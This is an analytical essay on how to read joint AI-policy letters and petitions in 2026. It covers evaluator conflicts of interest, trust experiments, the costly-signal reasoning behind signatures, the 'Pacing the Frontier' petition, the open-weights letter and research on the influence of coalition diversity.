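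Everyone signed the letter in a personal capacity, including Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI; Charles Foster, of METR's policy staff; and Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. So Gleave's personal signature doesn't suggest that FAR.AI supported this letter any less than the Senate letter, and Foster's signature doesn't commit METR.

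The second letter, *Trust Needs Evidence: Principles for Independent AI Evaluation*, appeared in October. Researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, developed it. Pielemeier describes its 141 signatories as academics, civil society leaders, company personnel and government representatives. They also want independent evaluation, with shared standards that would make results comparable between countries. Both think tanks have long avoided institutional positions, so their researchers' involvement does not mean that either one endorses the letter. Company and government staff rarely have the authority to commit their employers, so their signatures do not imply their employers' endorsement either.

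### Whether evaluators are asking for their own business

People who test AI models for a living stand to gain if companies have to give outside testers access. Many prominent signatories of *Minimum Conditions* run organisations that evaluate AI, including Transluce, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and one of the letter's conditions is secure funding for evaluators. An evaluator that signs the Senate letter is open to the same objection of self-interest, because that letter demands compulsory independent audits.

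How much an evaluator gains from compulsory evaluation depends on how it is funded. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a market rate, so more evaluation could mean more income. It refuses payment that depends on the results and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. Compulsory evaluation could still bring METR access, influence and donors, and could help it recruit. METR has to compete with AI companies for the same people, according to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

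In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The letter probably had little to do with this, since Anthropic had already committed to stronger outside assessment in September.

Other critics think evaluators are too close to the companies to be tough on them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced connections among the forum's members and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, was an adviser at OpenAI and then worked at a philanthropic fund before co-founding Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies and their investors had the same connections to the groups that inspected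 them.

The forum's main answer is AEF-1, its published standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's checks on employment miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator may soften its conclusions to get invited back. The letter's condition on retaliation only partly addresses this, since a company can choose another evaluator next time and give a different reason.

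Evaluators also face suspicion about their politics. On the day the letter appeared, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Someone could reasonably worry that these ties lead evaluators to exaggerate the danger. Bak-Coleman has the opposite worry, that ties to industry make them too lenient.

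Evaluators accused of only wanting business can fairly reply that their interest in testing doesn't make it a bad idea, and that many people with little to gain from it also support it. The conditions also restrict the evaluators, who could otherwise accept other work from the same companies. But evaluators would still depend on companies for future invitations unless someone else chose them and preferably paid for the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still depend on the companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.

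An evaluator that signs a letter for compulsory testing should say publicly whether it expects to earn money from the requirement. It would also be more persuasive if it supported arrangements under which it might lose some current clients.

### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

Much of the worry about neutrality rests on the assumption that the public trusts researchers less when they take sides. The best-known evidence for this comes from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden over Donald Trump in the 2020 presidential election. In an experiment the following summer, Zhang showed each of 4,260 American adults a short message about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design.

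Zhang's *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* reports that Trump supporters who saw *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden rated the journal much lower. Their rating of how well informed it was fell by 0.845 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the whole sample's answers are spread), and their rating of how unbiased it was fell by 0.633. Biden supporters' ratings rose only slightly.

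Zhang also offered participants articles about vaccines and new variants of the coronavirus, to test whether they would act on this loss of trust. Among Trump supporters, 22.9% of those who had seen the endorsement chose the article from *Nature*, compared with 37.1% of those who hadn't. The endorsement had no detectable effect on participants' views of the candidates, so *Nature* lost readers for its health information and apparently gained no influence over the election. A single experiment can't show how long the damage lasted. The journal's editors responded that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it.

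The endorsement's effect on trust in other scientists is less certain. *Political endorsements can affect scientific credibility* (2023), a summary in *Nature* itself, reported that some participants lost confidence in US scientists generally. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reproduced nearly all the results and confirmed the damage to the journal, but their additional tests gave weaker evidence of damage to the scientific community.

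A 2017 experiment on policy advocacy by John Kotcher and colleagues had a more reassuring result. They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. In different versions, he reported a finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, called for action in general, or argued for a particular policy (either limits on carbon pollution from coal power plants or more nuclear power plants). Participants found him about equally credible in every version except the one arguing for nuclear power.

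A letter on AI policy seems closer to Kotcher's experiment than to Zhang's. When a journal endorses a candidate, the other candidate's supporters learn that the journal is against them. AI regulation doesn't yet divide Americans so neatly by party, and the Senate letter had signatories from left and right. Zhang also distinguishes endorsements from policy advocacy, writing that scientists do not necessarily lose credibility by advocating policies, even on climate change.

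But neither experiment tested an institute's signature on a joint letter. Kotcher's scientist spoke only for himself, while an institute signs beside other organisations, some of which readers may dislike. Both experiments also measured public opinion, but an AI institute may care more about the opinions of a few hundred officials, journalists and company staff who know the field and will remember what it signed.

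The nuclear result is a reason for some caution about specific proposals, but it is hard to interpret. Endorsing coal limits, also a specific policy, did no harm. Participants may have disliked nuclear power, or they may not have expected a climate scientist to promote it. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement did more damage among people who had not expected it. If the same is true of letters, an institute with a long reputation for neutrality risks more by signing than one whose opinions are already well known.

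### Working through a request

NFID's *Advocacy Policy* (2025) sets out how the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, an American charity, handles the frequent requests it receives to sign letters. Staff first check that the letter fits the charity's mission, complies with the rules for charities and doesn't contradict a letter it has already signed. The letter must come from a partner organisation or a coalition to which the foundation belongs, and its information must be accurate and consistent with the evidence. At least three members of the executive committee must then approve it before the deadline.

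An AI institute could copy most of this but might want to relax two of the rules. Requiring the convener to be an existing partner would exclude new coalitions, including ones with unusual members. The foundation also refuses to sign any letter that industry partners have developed. A similar rule could have stopped an AI institute from signing the 2024 letter in support of the US AI Safety Institute, because a technology trade association helped lead it.

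Suppose an institute with 25 staff does technical research on AI safety and earns a third of its income from testing models for two developers. It receives the Senate letter on a Thursday and has until Monday to reply. Its researchers should first compare what they know with the letter's three demands and the reasons given for them.

| What the signatories assert | What the institute would need before agreeing |
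|---|---|
| Recent incidents show that models need more examination before deployment | Knowledge of the incidents, and preferably test results of its own |
| Advanced AI poses substantial catastrophic risks, and plausibly existential ones | Research on those risks, or senior staff who would defend the judgement in public |
| Leading AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust | A list of specific cases that supports such a general accusation |
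| Independent audits must be compulsory | Experience of what voluntary testing misses, and disclosure of its own income from testing |
| Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards | Legal or policy expertise, which many technical institutes lack |

For every row, the institute should be able to name someone who would defend the claim if a senator's aide called. It can rely on other people's research, but someone on the staff should have read it. The institute may well agree with the sentence about broken trust but find that nobody wants to explain it to the two developers. If the convener will not change the sentence, the institute should treat that reluctance as a reason not to sign, even if it likes the demands.

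The institute then has to consider its own interests. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest among staff who work on a risk assessment. METR writes down the full details and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The invented institute could apply the same test to its signature by listing its funders, its clients, the staff who used to work for them and any income it expects from compulsory audits. It should also ask whether it is tempted to refuse because signing might annoy a client. Refusing for that reason damages its independence as much as signing to please a donor.

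The person who receives the invitation shouldn't decide alone, because they often know the convener and feel awkward about saying no. The director and the head of the relevant research team could reasonably approve letters on subjects the institute has studied. The board could decide if the letter names a bill, attacks a client or asks for something that would bring the institute money. If the board can't be reached over a weekend, the institute should miss the deadline.

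Staff deserve to hear about the letter before the public does. A short anonymous poll on Friday would reveal most serious objections, but the director should not simply count votes. If twenty people with no expertise in audits approve and the two researchers who conduct them object, the researchers are probably right about the audits. If the disagreement is over values, the institute can still sign. For example, one employee may think the states should have no role in AI regulation. The institute should then make clear that the employee remains free to disagree publicly. Otherwise, the signature would discourage internal debate, as the Kalven committee feared.

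### Alternatives to a plain signature

An institute that supports most of a letter can ask to sign with a published note of its reservations, as Project Liberty Institute did with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. A note suits a broad declaration, where an organisation may agree with thirty principles and doubt four. It works less well for a short letter to legislators, whose staff may see only the list of names. If the institute's doubts concern the main demand, a note isn't enough to justify signing.

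Leaving the decision to individuals is easier, and it lets the people with relevant knowledge speak without asking their colleagues to agree. It protects the institute only partly, because readers will associate a chief executive's signature with the organisation even if a disclaimer says it is personal. Two signatories of *Minimum Conditions*, Rebecca Portnoff and Andrew Strait, are listed with "Personal Capacity" in place of an employer. Staff who don't want their employer named could ask for the same, although readers who don't recognise them will learn little from their names. The institute should apply the same rule whether or not it likes a particular signature.

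An institute that publishes its own statement can ask for exactly what its evidence supports. Twelve days after *Minimum Conditions* appeared, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a design in which developers make specific claims about safety and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applied the design to the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies. One of its six claims is that these monitors cover every internal use of the agents. A joint letter would have had little room for such detail. Apollo also disclosed in the November paper that it had a pilot with OpenAI, so readers could take its interest into account. However, a statement from one institute doesn't show that anyone else agrees, and writing it may take weeks of research time.

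The invented institute can also decline. Conveners sometimes take a refusal as opposition, so it helps to give the actual reason, such as that nobody on the staff has studied preemption. The institute could tell the convener on Monday that it supports independent audits, can't judge the demand about state laws and would be glad to answer senators' technical questions. It should also record the decision so that it can apply the same rule if the next invitation comes from the other side of the argument.

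## What a signature tells a reader

A published list of signatories doesn't show this deliberation. An institute that argued over a letter for four days is listed in the same way as one whose director agreed to it between meetings. To judge how much a signature means, a reader has to consider the text, who signed it and what they might have lost by signing.

A signature may show that an organisation agrees with the text, or with enough of it to sign. It may also show that the organisation treats the issue as a priority and would give up something else to get what the signatories request, that it doesn't mind its supporters seeing it beside the other signatories, or that it is ready to do more, such as sending someone to testify. Organisations often have one of these attitudes without the others. A consumer group can fully agree with a statement on AI audits and still spend the year working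 on credit card fees. A church can care deeply about chatbots and children but refuse to appear beside a union that it is fighting over wages.

### Easy letters and costly letters

A *costly signal* is an act that conveys information because those who do not mean it would find it too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Even if a course teaches nothing useful for the job, finishing it can show ability, provided less able people find it much harder to finish.

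As a hypothetical example, suppose a convener invites 1,000 organisations to sign a joint statement, and 30% of them consider binding rules on AI a priority. The statement could be easy to sign, such as a letter saying that AI should be safe, or riskier to sign, such as a letter supporting a specific bill that several large donors oppose.

| | Easy letter | Costly letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures from the 300 organisations that treat binding rules as a priority | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
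| Signatures from the other 700 | 280 (40%) | 35 (5%) |
| Total signatures | 520 | 215 |
| Share of signatories that treat binding rules as a priority | 46% | 84% |

Before seeing either list, a reader would give any one of these organisations a 30% chance of treating binding rules as a priority. If the organisation signed the letter that is easier to sign, the estimate rises to about 46% (240 out of 520), so the organisation still probably cares more about something else. If it signed the letter that is harder to sign, the estimate rises to about 84% (180 out of 215).

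The difference comes from the ratio between the two groups' signing rates. Committed organisations are twice as likely as the others to sign the easy letter, but twelve times as likely to sign the demanding one. An obstacle that reduces both groups' rates by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged. If a three-day deadline halved both rates for the easy letter, to 40% and 20%, the list would shrink to 260 names and look more exclusive, but the estimated chance that each signatory is committed would still be 46%.

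The harder letter loses 120 of the 300 committed organisations, compared with 60 for the easy letter. A convener who wants to show how widely people share a concern may therefore reasonably choose the easy text.

Several things can make signing costly:

- **A specific request.** Sam Altman of OpenAI did not sign the pause letter in 2023 and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, had no pause in it at all.
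- **Funders, clients or employers who object.** Geoffrey Hinton avoided criticising any AI company while he worked for Google. He signed the extinction statement the month after he left.
- **Unwelcome company.** A conservative family group that signs beside progressive campaigners may have to explain itself to its own donors, and so may the progressives.
- **Work afterwards.** A convener could require every signatory to send someone to two meetings with legislators. Organisations that only wanted their logo on the page would drop out.

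Signing the same statement can be much riskier for one organisation than for another. A group that exists to campaign for a pause in AI development risks nothing by calling for one, and its members might complain if it stayed silent, so readers learn almost nothing from its signature. They learn much more when an evaluator signs despite the risk of losing its largest client.

### What signatories of the pause letter meant

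The pause letter looks like a hard statement to sign, because it demanded so much. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they interviewed 21 signatories.

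Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and few said they had signed because they agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described, and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

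The respondents signed the moratorium letter for purposes other than securing a moratorium. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The respondents did agree that companies were developing AI too fast.

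A drastic demand can therefore be easier to sign than it looks. A professor who is sure that no company will pause can sign without worrying about the consequences of a pause, but Altman had to consider them because his company would have had to stop training.

The students wrote the paper for a university course, and their sample is small and far from random. Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signatories with complicated reasons may have been keener to explain them. MIT is overrepresented. The interviews took place about a month after the letter's date, when no company had paused, so it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. The interviewees approved how the students presented them, which guarded against misquotation but also let them soften what they had said. The paper can't show what share of signatories had such doubts. It does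 show that some prominent ones did, so a reader shouldn't assume that a signatory believes the text.

### The names on *Pacing the Frontier*

The July 2026 employee petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, is easier to examine because its organisers published so much about who signed it. Of its 1,134 signatories at launch, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the signatories, although Anthropic has a much smaller staff than OpenAI.

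That evening the researcher Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, or about 4% of the three together. Zvi reproduced the figures. Trask counted the signatures by searching the web page for each company's name and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Both methods are rough. The search counts some people twice, such as signatories whose entries read "Google DeepMind, Google". The DeepMind figure is probably also too high because the signatures include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the staff number appears to cover DeepMind alone.

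The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign the petition did not necessarily disagree with it. Some may never have received an invitation, and others may avoid signing anything. The gap between the companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff took little risk by signing, because their chief executive signed too and the company had already made a similar argument in June. The organisers may also have known more people there. Early recruitment mattered, since the list grew by less than a quarter between its launch and the autumn.

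The signatories also differ widely in what they know. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, as well as recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Zvi noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. A chief scientist's signature is some evidence that AI research may be close to automation, while a recruiter's is evidence of how people at the company feel.

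Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, were anonymous. Some of the 867 named ones are also hard to identify, because they appear under a single name or a pseudonym. One of them, an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon, wrote that he had signed with his real name but the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler". An anonymous signature can show agreement, but it doesn't show that the person is willing to face consequences for it, because neither colleagues nor employers can hold them to it. The large number of anonymous signatures does suggest that some employees thought signing openly might have bad consequences for them.

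Seventy signatories had also published comments, which show how much people who signed the same text disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

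The signatories agree that governments should prepare the means to slow AI development, and the number of signatures is good evidence only of that. A bill that imposed a slowdown next year would split them immediately. The comments come from only 6% of the signatories, so they can't show how common each view is.

Some people signed mainly to inform one another. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the petition helps establish *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that people at the various companies in China and the US could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down. An employee who worries about the pace of AI may say nothing for fear of being alone. A list of a thousand colleagues removes that fear, even if signing was easy.

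Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking and should be taken as a warning. Their agreement is somewhat less surprising given what they requested. A rule that slows every company harms each one much less than slowing down alone would, so rivals can want the same rule and still compete as hard as before.

### Employees and their employers

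People treated the list as the industry's opinion despite a notice on the petition's site that comments are personal. Meta is the clearest example of why that is a mistake. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed and wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. On the same day, as The Next Web reported, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he presented widely available superintelligence as a protection against control by a handful of companies and governments. Zhao's signature and title show that a very senior person at Meta is worried, but not that Meta would support any particular rule.

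An employee's signature can even be evidence that the employer is not doing what the statement calls for. When Google and OpenAI staff supported Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance uses in February, the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, and Axios wrote that the signatures could put pressure on them to adopt the same limits. Those employees probably took a greater risk than an Anthropic employee who signed the July petition alongside the chief executive.

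Employers can remove the doubt by speaking for themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in July. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI's endorsement was more conditional. It wrote that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman was not on the launch list, so a reader who checked only for chief executives would have misjudged OpenAI's position. The two endorsements are better evidence of company policy than several hundred employees' names, though neither includes a promise to slow the company's own work.

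### Names that are missing

In the illustration, 480 organisations did not sign the easy letter, and only 60 of them treated binding rules as a priority. A missing name would therefore lower a reader's estimate that an organisation has this priority from 30% to 12.5%. But every organisation there received an invitation. If half had never heard of the letter, a missing name would lower the estimate only to about 24%. Readers usually don't know who received an invitation, and conveners seldom publish refusals.

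The most conspicuous non-signatory of 2026 was Anthropic, which did not sign the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. *Open-weight* models are ones that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on them, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and not to treat ordinary *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another) as theft. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering action against such models.

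The list grew quickly from the 77 organisations that PPC Land first reported. Google and OpenAI held back, then signed over the weekend. Willison put the number at 235 companies by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations a day later (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Even Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed (State of AI, *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, 2026).

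Many people concluded that Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight AI. Its critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business, which depends on selling access to closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Anthropic answered on 27 July with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected their factual claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a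 virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. He also called for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic agreed with the signatories in opposing a ban but did not accept all of their reasons. A reader who knew only that it had not signed would have been wrong about whether it supported a ban, the most important question that week. Its statement came three days after the letter, when the accusations had already spread. An organisation that expects people to notice its absence would do better to publish its reasons on the same day as the letter.

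The signatures are not much easier to interpret, because Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models and signing did not oblige them to release any weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Refusing to sign was probably more damaging than signing that weekend, and therefore more informative.

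OpenAI also endorsed the employees' petition within days of signing the open-weight letter. The two texts are compatible, since a government could develop tools for pacing automated research and still leave most open-weight models alone. But an effective tool might one day require limiting the release of the most capable weights, and readers can't tell from the signatures which aim OpenAI would then give up.

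### Sincere support or market advantage

Almost every call for regulation from a large AI company draws an accusation like the one against Anthropic. Critics say these companies want a reputation for responsibility, or rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *Regulatory capture* is the control of a regulator by the companies it is supposed to regulate. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, describes how American airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

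A more careful version accepts that the companies are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require everyone to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does.

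A reader can't tell from a signature on a general call for regulation whether a company is sincere or opportunistic, because both kinds would sign. The ratio of their signing rates in the calculation is therefore close to one. Situations where the two would act differently would provide better evidence.

A company's support for regulation is better evidence of sincerity if the rules would hurt it more than its rivals. Support for audits it already undergoes is weak evidence, and so is support for a slowdown from whichever company is ahead, since a slowdown might preserve its lead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. They can't all have been protecting a lead over one another, but they could have been protecting themselves against newcomers and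 cheap open models. The most important detail of any agreement would therefore be whether it also restrained companies that had not joined.

Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those of start-ups and universities. A company that wanted to keep out start-ups would favour rules that applied to them, so his position counts against the simplest form of the charge. The charge could still be true, because the open models most likely to take Anthropic's customers are capable enough to need testing. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considered the company's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thought that restricting access might still favour large AI companies.

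A company's response when governments intervene reveals more than its signature, although Anthropic's record can be read in two ways. It has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February after it resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so reputation alone seems an unlikely motive. But when the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting export controls took two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. A cynic would say that the company supports regulation only when it applies to others. A supporter could reply that a company can favour regulation and still think a regulator made a mistake in a particular case. An outsider would need the technical evidence about the vulnerability to choose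 between these readings.

Private lobbying would be the best evidence of whether an organisation supports what it signed. If a company signs a call for compulsory testing and its lobbyists then ask senators to weaken the clause on testing, its signature was worth very little. American disclosure reports help only partly, because they name the bills an organisation lobbied on but need not state which side it took. Journalists, legislative staff and leaked drafts are more likely sources of that information.

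On the public evidence, Anthropic's support for regulation looks both sincere and convenient. It has accepted real losses in disputes with the government, and the rules it favours would probably suit it better than they would suit most of its competitors, but neither fact shows whether the rules are good. The companies that signed the open-weight letter deserve the same scrutiny, since many of them sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open models, or save money by building on them. Evaluators who ask for compulsory evaluation also stand to gain from it.

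### Questions for any list of names

1. Who had the authority to sign? For an individual, look for a separate statement by the employer before assuming that it agrees.
2. What would this signatory lose if the government granted the request? A developer might have to delay a product, while a campaign group might lose nothing.
3. How many could have signed? Two hundred names would be impressive from a profession of four hundred people and negligible from one of a million.
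4. How many of the signatories are independent of one another? Ten groups with the same main funder may represent one decision.
5. When did each name arrive? The first organisation to sign a controversial text takes a bigger risk than the two-hundredth.
6. What else has the signatory signed, and could a legislator satisfy both texts?
7. What has it done since? Testimony, detailed comments on a bill or a member of staff who works on the issue would all suggest that it treats the request as a priority.
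8. If an expected name is missing, did that organisation receive an invitation, and has it explained its decision?

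## Whether joint statements change policy

Political scientists have studied whether bills do better when more organisations, or more varied ones, support them. Nearly all of this research is about subjects other than AI. Most of it also looks at bills that already exist, whereas many AI statements ask for a law that nobody has drafted.

### How many names, and how varied

Organisations in California can write to the committee considering a bill, and the committee's staff list the supporters and opponents in their analysis. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) used these lists to study 1,914 bills from 2001 to 2020 in fields that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. About 5,700 organisations wrote letters, and the average bill received six in support and two in opposition. About 60% of the bills got through committee.

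To measure variety, the researchers sorted the organisations by type and subject and calculated an *effective number* of kinds. They squared each kind's share of the letters, added the squares and divided one by the total. If ten letters come from ten different kinds of organisation, the effective number is 10. If they come from five kinds, but conventional energy organisations wrote six of them, it is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5.

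The same calculation gives an effective number of 3.8 for the September 2026 letter to the Senate, based on a rough sorting of its twenty organisations. Eight work mainly on AI, four are consumer groups or technology watchdogs, four campaign on democracy or progressive causes, three work on children, young people or families, and one works on economic policy. Adding five more AI safety groups would have reduced the number to 3.0, while adding five trade unions would have raised it to 4.8.

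Cohen and colleagues then combined variety and quantity in one index, ln(1 + *N*) × √(1 + *S*), where *N* is the effective number and *S* is the number of supporters who did not regularly lobby. A bill that scored 0 had a predicted 52% chance of getting through committee, compared with 84% for a bill that scored 7. Among bills that ten or more regular lobbyists had also written to support, the chance did not vary with the score.

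The gap of 32 percentage points partly reflects the difference between bills that people cared about and bills they ignored, because a score of 0 means that nobody wrote in support. The index also combines the number of supporters with their variety, so very different coalitions can get the same score. One bill scored about 7 with 51 supporters of nearly the same kind, and another got a similar score with 23 supporters who were much more varied. When the researchers separated number from variety, variety was still associated with success.

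Geoff Lorenz found something similar in Congress when he compared interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 (LegBranch, *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*). Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many industries and causes. With other things equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Donations to politicians made no detectable difference. Lorenz thinks that committee chairs have time for only a few bills and treat variety as an early sign that a bill can win votes from many kinds of district. MapLight, a non-profit, collected the positions, and Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) caution in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that its research methods affected what it recorded.

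Among 33,176 California bills from 1997 to 2018, each supporter above the average was associated with 1–3% higher odds of passing both chambers. The odds were 20–25% higher for bills with the greatest possible variety of supporters than for bills with only one kind, which would raise a 60% chance to about 65%. Coalitions that were both very large and very varied gained less than these figures suggest, especially if they included groups representing racial minorities. This disadvantage disappeared when coalition members had often supported the same bills before. A convener may therefore do better with a varied group of organisations that know one another than with a large group that don't.

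One group's endorsement can sometimes matter as much as dozens of others. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) collected 93,967 "Dear Colleague" letters, which House members send one another to promote their bills, among other things. They looked for interest group endorsements in the letters on 6,633 bills, and measured how well connected each group was by which groups had signed Supreme Court briefs together.

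A bill with no endorsements was predicted to attract 33 cosponsors. An endorsement from a moderately well-connected group, such as the Anti-Defamation League, raised this to 38, and one from a very well-connected group, such as Planned Parenthood, raised it to 51. Reaching 51 with ordinary groups would have taken 61 endorsements. When the whole House voted, a group's connections no longer had a direct effect, but the number of endorsers had a small one. The predicted chance of passing was 9% with no endorsers, 10% with ten and 20% with seventy-five. By the same formula, twenty organisations, as many as signed the letter to the Senate, would raise it to about 11%.

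Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues think members of Congress rely on a quick cue when they have thousands of bills to consider, and look for broader support once a vote could hurt them. The organiser of a joint statement on AI regulation might therefore seek one signatory that every congressional office recognises while a bill is new, and a longer list of signatories before the vote.

### Party, attention and audience

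When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it has to read the public's comments and respond to them in the final version. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that several organisations had signed together on nearly 350 proposed rules. Coalitions had more influence when they mixed types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, but not when they mixed Democratic and Republican groups. So having signatories from left and right, which conveners of AI letters like to point out, doesn't seem to sway federal agencies.

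Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in an interview that she measured influence with plagiarism-detection software. The more wording a final rule shared with a comment, the more influence she assumed the comment had. Some shared wording could come from comments quoting the agency's own draft, so she removed those quotations by hand from one year's roughly 225 comments. The new scores correlated at about 92% with the old ones. It is less clear whether better-resourced coalitions had more influence. According to the summary of her article they did, but she said in the interview that she had seen no such advantage.

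A one-page letter to senators is quite different from a technical comment that an agency must answer. Elected politicians also worry about attacks from the other party, which agency officials mostly don't, so a list of signatories from both left and right may still reassure them, though Dwidar's results can't show whether it does.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Varied coalitions were more likely than uniform ones to get what they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less likely on issues that attracted few. Junk suggests that when many groups are watching, policymakers are more afraid of approving something with narrow support, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences. Her sample contained only 122 coalitions, too few to show much about any one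 subject.

Dwidar, by contrast, found that coalitions had more influence on quiet issues. Both results can be true, because any coalition does better when it faces little opposition, and a varied membership may help most when many groups are lobbying, as they are on American AI legislation in late 2026. Fewer groups contest which fields belong in a European register, so a few organisations that know the register well may do better there than a broad coalition.

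### Promising bills attract signatures

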